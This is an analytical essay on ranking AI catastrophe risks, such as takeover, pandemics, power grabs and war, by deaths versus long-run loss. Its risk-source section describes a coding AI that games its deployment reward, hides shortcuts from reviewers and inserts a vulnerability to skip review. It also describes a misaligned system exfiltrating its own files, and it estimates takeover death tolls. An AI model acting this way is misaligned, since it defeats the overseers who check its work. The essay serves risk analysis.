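# Ranking AI Risks by Harm to People Alive Today or by Effects on the Long-Run Future

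## AI risk sources and two ways of valuing a catastrophe

People who worry about advanced AI usually worry about several disasters. Terrorists might use an AI system to help build a weapon. AI systems might act against the people who built them and end up in control. A president or the head of an AI company might use AI to take power and keep it. AI might also push rival states into a war that neither wanted. Nobody can work on all of these equally, so people rank them by estimating how likely each disaster is and judging how bad it would be. Most of the public argument is about likelihood. Judging how bad a catastrophe would be requires deciding whether to count only the harm to the people it kills and deprives today, or also the loss of the long future it cuts off or spoils. Philosophers have disagreed about that for decades.

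### Where a catastrophe could come from

A *risk source* is the origin of a possible AI catastrophe. A typical list has four: misuse, misalignment, accident and structural pressure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent definitions. It sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches highly skilled people on a wide range of intellectual tasks) without severe harm. The paper sorts risks mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because defending against a hostile person differs from defending against a hostile machine.

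*Misuse* is deliberate harm by a person, such as a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure, or an amateur who gets step-by-step help in acquiring and releasing a dangerous pathogen. Shah and colleagues add that the user must be acting against the developer's intent. That condition makes sense for a company protecting its own product, but it excludes harm by the developer. A *power grab*, in which a company head or a government uses its own AI systems to seize lasting control of a state or the world, would therefore not count as misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) defines misuse more loosely as people using AI unethically, which covers this case and is the better definition for ranking risks.

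*Misalignment* is harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developers' intent. Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly. A system counts as knowing the reason for its harmful output if researchers could in principle find that reason in the system or its training, even if the system cannot put it into words. In one of their examples, a coding system earns reward each time its code is deployed. It learns to get code deployed, which is not quite the same as learning to write good code, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Once the developers trust it and relax their checks, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. The extreme case is a *misaligned AI takeover*, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power.

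An *accident* involves no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, causing a blackout. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used "accident" for any harm from systems behaving in unintended ways, which would include misalignment, but the narrower sense is more useful now that people treat misalignment as a separate danger. Shah and colleagues think accidents are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to do severe harm, since ordinary safety engineering works well when nothing is trying to defeat it. They make exceptions for AI research that stumbles on a destructive technology without recognising it, and for armed forces that deploy unreliable systems because their rivals might.

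*Structural pressure* is harder to picture, because it can create danger even when nobody acts maliciously and every machine works as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest testing for it by asking whether the danger would have been much the same if one person or one system had behaved differently. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on states keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI made it possible to track submarines and mobile missiles well enough to destroy them, even a state with purely defensive aims would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war might involve no AI on the battlefield. They compare this to the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, though historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

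Real cases can fall under more than one risk source. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and early commentators blamed its vision software, which would make the death an accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Shah and colleagues say their risk areas can overlap and do not cover everything; a misaligned system might, for instance, recruit a criminal to help smuggle its own files out of the laboratory. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, instead uses three categories and places loss of control under "malfunctions"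 with ordinary unreliability. Any of these schemes will do for a ranking if the ranker assigns each mixed scenario to only one source, so that it is not counted twice.

### The same source, very different outcomes

The source of a catastrophe tells you little about its size. Misuse of AI could produce a pathogen that kills thousands of people before doctors contain it. It could also lead to what Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, call entrenchment. In their scenario, an authoritarian country is the first to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain) and uses its lead to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellion, and an AI army removes the possibility of a coup. Before dying, the leader hands control to an AI successor with the same ideology. Such a regime might kill relatively few people but last as long as civilisation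 does.

The outcomes of an AI takeover vary just as widely. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four: extinction; near-extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives; and loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people much freedom in private life. They count all of these except loss of control alone as humanity failing to survive. People who disagree about whether misalignment is worse than misuse may therefore only be picturing different outcomes, such as a poisoned city and human extinction.

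An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Because the loss must be permanent, a worldwide collapse from which people later recover is only a global catastrophe, as the reference entry *Existential catastrophe* points out. A pandemic that killed a billion people would therefore not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, though a permanent tyranny could be one even if it killed nobody.

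Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys a dispute over whether existential catastrophe should be defined by lost potential or by lost expected value, meaning value weighted by probability. Suppose a dictatorship has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever ending. Strictly speaking, humanity's potential remains, but nearly all of the value anyone could reasonably expect is gone. The difference matters most for power grabs, because any claim that a power grab is permanent is a forecast.

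### What makes an outcome worse

On the *total view*, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives. In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about how to compare outcomes with different populations, Greaves defines an outcome's value as the number of people in it multiplied by their average wellbeing, with zero set at the point where a life becomes worth living. Adding a person with a good life makes the world better, just as improving an existing life does.

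Many people find that odd. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Greaves quotes, expressed the contrary view: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and failing to create happy people harms nobody, because those people never exist. Versions of the view differ over whose interests count, such as those of everyone alive now or of everyone who will exist whatever we do.

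*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017) describes a case that clearly separates the two views. Suppose we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. On the person-affecting principle, nothing has gone wrong, because this is worse for no one. Parfit thought the principle deeply mistaken, because our successors could achieve so much over the next million or billion years. But he granted that it is not obviously mistaken, since one may well doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one.

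AI extinction differs from Parfit's case, in which everyone lives a long life and loses nothing they wanted. About eight billion people would die early, and each death would be worse for somebody, so extinction is still among the worst things that could happen on the person-affecting view. That view leaves out the further loss of everyone who would have come later. The total view counts this loss in full, and if humanity would otherwise have lasted a long time, it makes up most of the total loss.

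Both views have implications that are hard to accept. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, however well off, there is a better, enormous one in which every life is barely worth living. A person-affecting view that counts only people alive now gives no reason to prefer a blissful life to a hellish one for a generation not yet born, which seems plainly wrong. Greaves reports a series of theorems showing that no theory can meet all the requirements that seem compelling at first sight, and concludes that choosing a theory comes down to deciding which intuition one is least reluctant to give up. It therefore makes more sense to work out the ranking under each view and compare the results than to try to settle the ethics first.

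*Longtermism* is a different sort of claim, about what to work on. It holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger thesis, that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future (everything from roughly a century out), and does much more good there than in the near term. They first assume the total view, then argue that their thesis doesn't require it. Someone with a person-affecting view will find extinction less bad, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, but there are other ways to affect the long run, such as influencing who or what ends up ruling it. A person can also hold the total view and reject longtermism, because they think nothing we do now has effects we can foresee centuries from now.

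### Three attitudes that are easy to confuse

Caring about people alive today, caring about the near term and believing that AI takeover is science fiction are three separate positions, and each affects a ranking of AI risks differently. People arguing about AI tend to present them together, as if they were one outlook.

Someone who cares only about people alive today can still have reason to care about the far future, because those people might live to see it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) deliberately leaves out future generations and considers only people now living, who have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that held everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Bostrom calls this figure conservative, though many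 readers will disagree. The conceptual point holds even if such medicine is doubtful. At that death rate, about 93% of an existing person's expected years would lie more than a century away, well inside what Greaves and MacAskill call the far future.

Concern for the near term also doesn't require person-affecting ethics. An official who discounts future benefits at 3% a year gives a year of life a century from now about a twentieth of the weight of a year today, regardless of who lives it. The same official could still regard the birth of a baby next year as an improvement to the world.

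Doubt about speculative risks is a judgment about their probability, and people can hold it under either way of valuing a catastrophe. Someone with the total view may think an AI takeover very unlikely and put pandemics first, while someone who counts only the living may think it quite likely and fear it greatly. Cappelen and colleagues also question whether doubt is as modest as it sounds. They argue that anyone confident that humanity will survive has to believe at least one of four stories: that scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, that the world bans the research, that powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy us, or that people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Each story has its own difficulties, and predicting that one will come true is as speculative as predicting disaster.

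### If two people agree on the facts

If two people agree on every probability and disagree only about ethics, how much will their rankings of the risk sources differ?

The expected harm from a source is the sum, over every outcome it could lead to, of the outcome's probability multiplied by its badness. The two people agree on the probabilities and disagree about the badness, but they may still rank the sources the same way. Suppose one risk is a takeover that kills all eight billion people and another is a pandemic that kills one billion, after which the survivors rebuild. Someone who counts only the deaths of existing people considers the takeover eight times as bad, and ranks it first unless the pandemic is more than eight times as likely. On the total view, which also counts the lost future, the takeover is far more than eight times as bad, so it ranks first across a much wider range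 of probabilities. The two people therefore disagree only if the pandemic is more than eight times as likely but not likely enough to rank first on the total view too.

Real risk sources lead to many outcomes, and deaths are only part of the harm. A proper answer takes several steps:

1. Lay out the outcomes each source could lead to, with a probability for each.
2. Count the deaths.
3. Add the *lost benefits*, the longer and better lives existing people would have had if advanced AI had gone well.
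4. Add the value of the long-run future, for those who count it.
5. Put a value on rulers or values that have become nearly impossible to change.
6. Work out what the ranking implies for action, including for people unsure which moral view is correct.
7. Change the probabilities and see whether the ethical choice still makes a difference.

Step 6 is needed because the most harmful risk is not always the top priority. Extra money may hardly reduce it, or plenty of people may already work on it. Work on one source of risk can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that faithfully does what people want is also useful to people who want to do terrible things. They think alignment methods without this side effect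 are possible in principle. Until such methods exist, someone who ranked misalignment first and put every resource into alignment could increase the risk of misuse.

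## Setting out the outcomes and their probabilities

Ranking a source of risk requires three numbers. P is the probability that the event happens within some period. D is the share of people now alive whom it would kill. L is the *long-run loss*, the share of the long-run future's expected value that it would destroy. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths are P × D × 8 billion, and the expected long-run loss is P × L. Someone who counts only deaths among people now alive can ignore L. On the total view, L matters far more than D.

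D and L are averages over everything the event could lead to. D is 50% for a takeover that is certain to kill half of humanity, and also for one with even odds of killing everyone or no one, because the expected deaths are the same. For L, extinction would destroy close to 100% of the future's value, and a disaster from which the survivors fully rebuild would destroy close to none. An event with a one-in-fifty chance of ending civilisation for good, and no lasting effect otherwise, therefore has an L of about 2%.

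Public forecasts often combine these numbers into one. The figure in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) is P multiplied by the chance that the event ends in extinction. Two people could both give a figure of 10% and still disagree widely about how likely a takeover is. One might put P at 10% and think a takeover would certainly kill everyone, while the other puts P at 40% and thinks one takeover in four would.

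### Forecasts of a takeover

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, put the risk of AI systems taking over within the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk would be significantly higher if developers push ahead at full speed. He sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the labs slow down, and thinks people would quite likely lose control of their systems along the way. He argues that slowing down at that point would be painful because the labs' security is too weak to stop a rival from stealing the models or methods. In lectures in Toronto a week earlier, he put the risk near 50% over the next three years, but only if the labs take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year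 AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, gave his estimate in an open letter to his family. Deccan Chronicle covered it in *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (2026), the letter compares the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 to a coin toss, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown. Jurkovic's figure and Christiano's three-year figure both assume that nobody slows down. Ranking the risks requires the overall probability, which includes the chance of a slowdown and could be a good deal lower, particularly if warnings like these have some effect.

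Larger groups give lower estimates. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about the chance, by 2050, of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put this at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI a capable assistant to human workers, and at 5% if progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These figures are an imperfect guide to the chance of takeover, because a takeover that killed fewer people would not count and an AI-caused catastrophe of another kind might. The respondents also answered before the autumn's evidence about the pace of AI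 research.

That evidence matters because a takeover requires systems far more capable than today's, so P depends partly on when they arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance of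 happening by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Several of their simpler extrapolations still gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less convinced. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded a conversation in which Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the update, disagreed about a feedback loop. In this loop, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and so speed up their own improvement. Erdil puts the chance of the loop producing a huge jump over the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

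This disagreement matters less than it sounds for a ranking that runs to 2050. Even on Erdil's dates, full automation is more likely than not to come by 2040, which leaves a decade in which things could go wrong. A later date should lower P somewhat, because people would have more time to prepare. Most of the remaining disagreement about P is over what goals very capable systems would have and whether anyone could stop them.

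### How many people a takeover would kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates D for a takeover, cause by cause. He estimates that a takeover would kill about 50% of people now living, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He uses broad definitions, counting as death any change made to someone without their consent that is so drastic they become a very different person, and counting any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years.

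Most of the deaths come from industrial expansion. AI systems with effectively all power might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and unless they had a reason to keep people alive, everyone would die as a by-product. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems would eventually control, so a very faint motive could be enough. The systems might care about people slightly, or other powerful beings, such as aliens they later meet, might reward them for sparing people.

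Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a faint motive to save people at about 85%. There is then perhaps a 20% chance that the motive fails to save them, for instance because the AI is impatient or because several AI systems are racing each other. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that a faint motive is enough (0.85 × 0.8). Greenblatt then allows for stronger motives, and for AI systems that do not want rapid expansion at all. He estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Adding the cases where fewer people die, he estimates that expansion kills about 30% of people on average.

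Greenblatt adds two smaller causes. An AI might want to kill people, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training, and he gives that about an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. The takeover might also kill many people, because killing people makes it easier to win or to keep power. In the cases where expansion does not cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Including expansion, the chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds about 25 points and brings the expected share of people killed to about 50%.

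The result depends heavily on the 85% figure, which is a guess. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would mean that nearly everyone dies in a takeover. The commenter argues that getting an AI to care about people in a way that survives its becoming superintelligent would take so much success at alignment that there would probably be no takeover.

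John Clark Levin also expects more deaths, but for a different reason. He thinks the likely outcomes are either few deaths or near-total extinction, with little in between. People who could see the oceans about to boil would fight, so they would either beat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and then deaths can jump more than tenfold. Levin compares this pattern to plane crashes, where roughly half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board and only a small minority kill about a third or a half. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly work out what it would lose by sparing people, since current systems that defy their users often seem to have lapsed into something closer to delusion.

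Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From these he calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That figure follows if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers, since they total 37 points and their expected deaths are 29 points plus about half of 8, or 33, which is about 89% of 37. But some of the 63% could also be takeovers in which the AI systems seize power and leave nearly everyone alive, and Greenblatt's definition includes such cases. Counting them would lower Levin's average, so part of the gap between 50% and 89% may be a difference in definitions.

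Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements of this kind should not change what people with typical worldviews do, and that seems right for anyone mainly concerned with the long-run future. The disagreements matter more to someone who counts only people alive today, because expected deaths are proportional to D. But raising D from 50% to 89% less than doubles expected deaths, while credible people's estimates of P differ by a factor of twenty or more.

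### How likely an AI-assisted pandemic is

Researchers have studied pandemics in more detail than any other AI catastrophe. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The experts also estimated the chance if AI reached particular capabilities. Their median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

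Most participants expected AI to pass that test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model passed when the institute and SecureBio, its partner in the follow-up, tested it in 2025. This doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5%, because the forecasters may have been wrong about what the test shows as well as about when AI would pass it. Safeguards also lowered the estimates substantially. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if developers also kept their best models closed and guarded them against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

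The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. Most of them slightly lowered their 2028 outbreak forecasts after seeing the results, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The superforecasters predicted the trial better than the biosecurity and virology experts, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the experts' medians.

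Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a narrower risk, that of one person or a very small group engineering a virus to cause an epidemic. The model has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of training;
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share whom something would still catch or stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
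- the chance that an attack takes off into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus, and also helps attackers plan. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, to nearly a million. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises less, about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because Righetti assumes that most of the newcomers are far less inclined to try than the small group of trained biologists. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

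Righetti's 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the range for expected deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians, with the probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths reaching 8,000. All these estimates assume no new safeguards and leave out attacks by states and large organisations.

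Righetti and the institute arrive at similar yearly probabilities, but the agreement offers little reassurance because the institute helped run a survey for Righetti's report and the two are estimating different things. A more serious problem is that nobody can check either estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records, whereas there have been effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks for forecasters to study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, treats checking such estimates against reality as a key unsolved problem and adds that different groups of human experts disagree.

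### The inputs for the worked example

The worked example covers four events between now and the end of 2050. Its numbers illustrate how ethical choices affect a ranking and are not forecasts, though they lie within the range that informed people defend, where such a range exists. The *main inputs* and the *low-takeover inputs* differ only in the probability of takeover.

| Event by 2050 (illustrative) | P, main inputs | P, low-takeover inputs | D | L |
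|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 10% | 0.5% | 50% | 80% |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Power grab | 5% | 5% | 1% | 40% |
| AI-driven great-power war | 5% | 5% | 20% | 2% |

A takeover probability of 10% over 24 years is low compared with Christiano's and Jurkovic's figures, which cover only the next few years, but it is at the high end of what the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel implies. If half of all takeovers would kill more than a tenth of humanity, which is roughly in line with Greenblatt's reasoning, a 10% chance of takeover means a 5% chance of a catastrophe on that scale. The panel's median expert gave the same 5% figure for 2050 under rapid progress. But that figure covers every way AI could directly cause so many deaths, so it implies a 10% chance of takeover only if takeovers account for all of the risk.

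The low-takeover inputs reflect a sceptical view, but not an eccentric one. Someone who expects slow progress might accept the panel's 1% and think takeover accounts for a quarter of it. That gives a 0.25% chance of a takeover that kills more than a tenth of humanity and, if half of takeovers are that deadly, a 0.5% chance of takeover overall.

For takeover, D is Greenblatt's 50%. L is 80%, on the assumption that AI systems that seized power against people's wishes would create little of value in the future, though perhaps some.

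The pandemic's P should include only the risk that AI adds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study, AI adds about 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk without safeguards and about 0.1 with them. Over 24 years at a constant rate, that comes to about 25% and 2%. The example's 10% lies between the two, as it might if governments and companies adopted some of the safeguards, but late.

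The pandemic's death toll is much harder to defend. A D of 5% means 400 million deaths, which is 160 times Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million for an epidemic that takes off (the range is 0.1 to 10 million). The biorisk study counts epidemics that kill as few as 100,000 people, about one in 80,000 of those alive. A 5% average is possible only if a minority of pandemics are vastly worse than the typical one, perhaps because a state or a well-funded group designed the pathogen. If one pandemic in four killed a fifth of humanity and the rest killed comparatively few, the average would be 5%.

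The one-in-four figure implies a 2.5% chance, by 2050, of a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity. The closest evidence on whether this is plausible is a 2022 forecasting tournament. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 3%. The example is therefore close to the experts' view or more pessimistic, and far more pessimistic than the superforecasters'. However, only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and they did so before ChatGPT was released, so none of them could have known what AI would be able to do by 2026. Using Righetti's death toll instead would cut expected pandemic deaths by a factor of 160.

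The two groups in the tournament differed even more over L. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01%, about one-eightieth of their estimate for a catastrophe. The experts' was 1%, a third of their estimate for a catastrophe. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. If one AI-assisted pandemic in four is a catastrophe on this scale, the superforecasters' ratio gives an L of about 0.3% and the experts' gives about 8%. The example's 0.5% is much closer to the superforecasters' figure.

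The estimates for war have less evidence behind them than those in any other row. A D of 20% means 1.6 billion deaths, which is hard to picture without a large nuclear exchange and the famine that might follow. The panel's question about catastrophes "directly caused by AI" would probably not cover a war that began because AI made one state fear for its missiles and submarines. The example's 5% is a judgment about how likely AI is to push rival powers into a war they would otherwise have avoided, and its L of 2% is based on the assumption that survivors would nearly always rebuild.

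The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a forecast related to the power grab, estimating how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. China and Russia already are. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight, all democracies, would join them. Democracies can backslide without anyone using AI to seize power, and they can recover, so a 5% chance of a lasting power grab by 2050 seems reasonable. The D of 1%, or 80 million people, allows for repression and for fighting over who rules.

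No survey or historical record gives the L of a power grab. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of a catastrophe related to AGI at 26.0% and treats more than half of that, 14.3 points, as recoverable, but we can't tell from these figures how long an AI-backed regime would last. The example's 40% is easiest to understand as the chance that a power grab becomes permanent multiplied by the share of the future's value that a permanent one would destroy. If those were 50% and 80%, L would be 40%. If the chance of permanence were only 10%, L would be 8%. Past dictatorships have all ended or changed hands, which favours the lower figure, but none of them had police and soldiers who could not refuse an order.

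## Counting deaths and deciding who counts

Someone who counts only deaths among people now alive can rank the four events by P × D. With the main inputs, the expected death toll from a takeover is 10% × 50% = 5% of everyone alive, or 400 million people.

| Event by 2050 (illustrative) | P × D, main inputs | Expected deaths | P × D, low-takeover inputs | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 5% | 400 million | 0.25% | 20 million |
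| AI-driven great-power war | 1% | 80 million | 1% | 80 million |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 0.5% | 40 million | 0.5% | 40 million |
| Power grab | 0.05% | 4 million | 0.05% | 4 million |

A takeover ranks first on the main inputs, scoring five times as high as war, and third on the low-takeover inputs. Two people using these different inputs would disagree about one probability but not about ethics.

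### How unlikely a takeover would have to be

The pandemic outranks a takeover only if the takeover's P is below 1%, because the pandemic's P × D is 0.5% and the takeover's D is 50%. Dividing another event's P × D by the takeover's D gives the threshold for that event, which is 2% for war and 0.1% for the power grab.

Informed people's estimates of takeover risk fall on both sides of these thresholds. Paul Christiano's estimate for the next year alone is nearer 10% than 1%, which is probably above all of them. The sceptic behind the low-takeover inputs puts the risk at 0.5%, below the thresholds for war and the pandemic. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 1.5% would rank war first, takeover second and the pandemic third.

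The thresholds also depend on D. If a takeover would kill 89% of people, as John Clark Levin calculates, the pandemic's threshold falls to about 0.6%. If it would kill only 10%, the threshold rises to 5%, and many forecasters would then rank the pandemic ahead.

Counting deaths raises misuse in the ranking. The main inputs give the pandemic and the takeover the same probability, so their scores differ only because of severity. The takeover is 10 times worse by deaths, D (50% against 5%), and 160 times worse by long-run loss, L (80% against 0.5%). Ranking by deaths instead of long-run loss therefore shrinks the takeover's lead over the pandemic by a factor of 16 but doesn't eliminate it. Even if a takeover were impossible, the pandemic would rank below war, which has twice its score. The pandemic would come first only if the chance of a takeover were under 1% and the chance of an AI-driven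 war were under 2.5%.

The pandemic ranks much lower if its death toll comes from Righetti's model, in which AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or 300,000 over 25 years. The expected toll of a takeover, 400 million, is more than a thousand times higher. With Righetti's figure, the pandemic ranks below even the power grab, and it outranks a takeover only if the chance of a takeover by 2050 is below about one in 13,000.

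Righetti also considers AI that helps attackers find dangerous viruses, which raises expected deaths to 50,000 a year, with a 90% range that reaches 984,000. Even if deaths stayed at the top of that range for 25 years, they would total about 25 million, and the threshold would be about 0.6%. Anyone who ranks misuse first by deaths must therefore either think a takeover is very unlikely or be worried mainly about attackers the model leaves out, such as states and large organisations.

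### Fewer of today's people will be there later

D is a share of the people alive now, but an event in 2050 would affect a different population. UNCTAD's *Age structure* (2023), which uses United Nations projections, has 9.7 billion people alive in 2050, of whom 2.0 billion will be under 15, or about 134 million for each year of age. That is also roughly the current number of births per year, since UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives 4.7 million babies as 3.5% of the yearly total. At that rate, about 3.2 billion of the people alive in 2050 have not been born yet. The other 6.5 billion are already alive and make up about four-fifths of today's population.

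A takeover in 2050 that killed half of humanity, regardless of age, would kill nearly 4.9 billion people, but only about 40% of those alive now, because about a fifth of them would already have died. If the risk is spread evenly from now to 2050, counting only people alive today lowers the takeover's expected deaths by about a tenth, from 400 million to about 360 million.

The same reduction applies to war, pandemics and power grabs, so it changes the ranking only if some events are likely to come sooner than others. The assumption that most favours ranking the pandemic higher is that every pandemic happens immediately and every takeover happens in 2050. The threshold then rises from 1% to about 1.3%, which would matter to very few people.

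Over longer periods the correction is large. By the end of 2091, everyone alive today who has survived will be at least 65. UN DESA expects 2.2 billion people to be 65 or older by the late 2070s, and even if that number grows somewhat by 2091, less than a third of today's population will still be alive. Someone who counts only living people should therefore give a takeover in the 2090s less than a third of the weight of the same takeover next year. They should care about when very powerful AI arrives as well as how dangerous it is.

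Counting years of life instead of deaths makes the correction larger. UN DESA projects an average lifespan of about 77 years in mid-century. A 30-year-old who would otherwise live to 77 loses 47 years by dying today and 23 by dying in 2050, unless advanced AI would have greatly extended their life.

### Alive now, certain to exist, or actual

Leaving out the 3.2 billion people not yet born is hard to defend. If a pandemic kills a 20-year-old woman in 2050, her death is as bad for her as death next year would be for a 20-year-old alive today. Greaves distinguishes several ways of deciding whose wellbeing matters, and the woman's wellbeing counts differently depending on which one is used.

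*Presentism* counts only people who exist at the time of the decision, so in 2026 it gives her no weight. Greaves finds few, if any, serious defenders of this view. It is indifferent to whether people who don't yet exist will live in bliss or in hell, and its recommendations change over time. A presentist government will not pay to protect her now, though it can predict that it will give her full weight from 2030, when some of the cheapest ways of protecting her may be gone.

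*Necessitarianism* counts only people who will exist whichever option we choose. Many children will be born in the 2030s whatever governments do about AI, but which children are born will largely depend on those decisions. Parfit points out that if your parents' lives had gone even slightly differently before they conceived you, they would have had a different child. A decision to halt or speed up AI development would change people's jobs, moves and meetings all over the world, and within a few years hardly any newborn would be someone who would have existed anyway. For large choices about AI, necessitarianism therefore gives almost the same answer as presentism, including the timing correction.

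It also has an odd feature of its own, which Greaves illustrates with parents who can have a child and treat her well, have the same child and treat her badly, or have no child. Because the child doesn't exist in the third option, her wellbeing doesn't count, even when comparing the first two. If the parents couldn't remain childless, her wellbeing would count in full.

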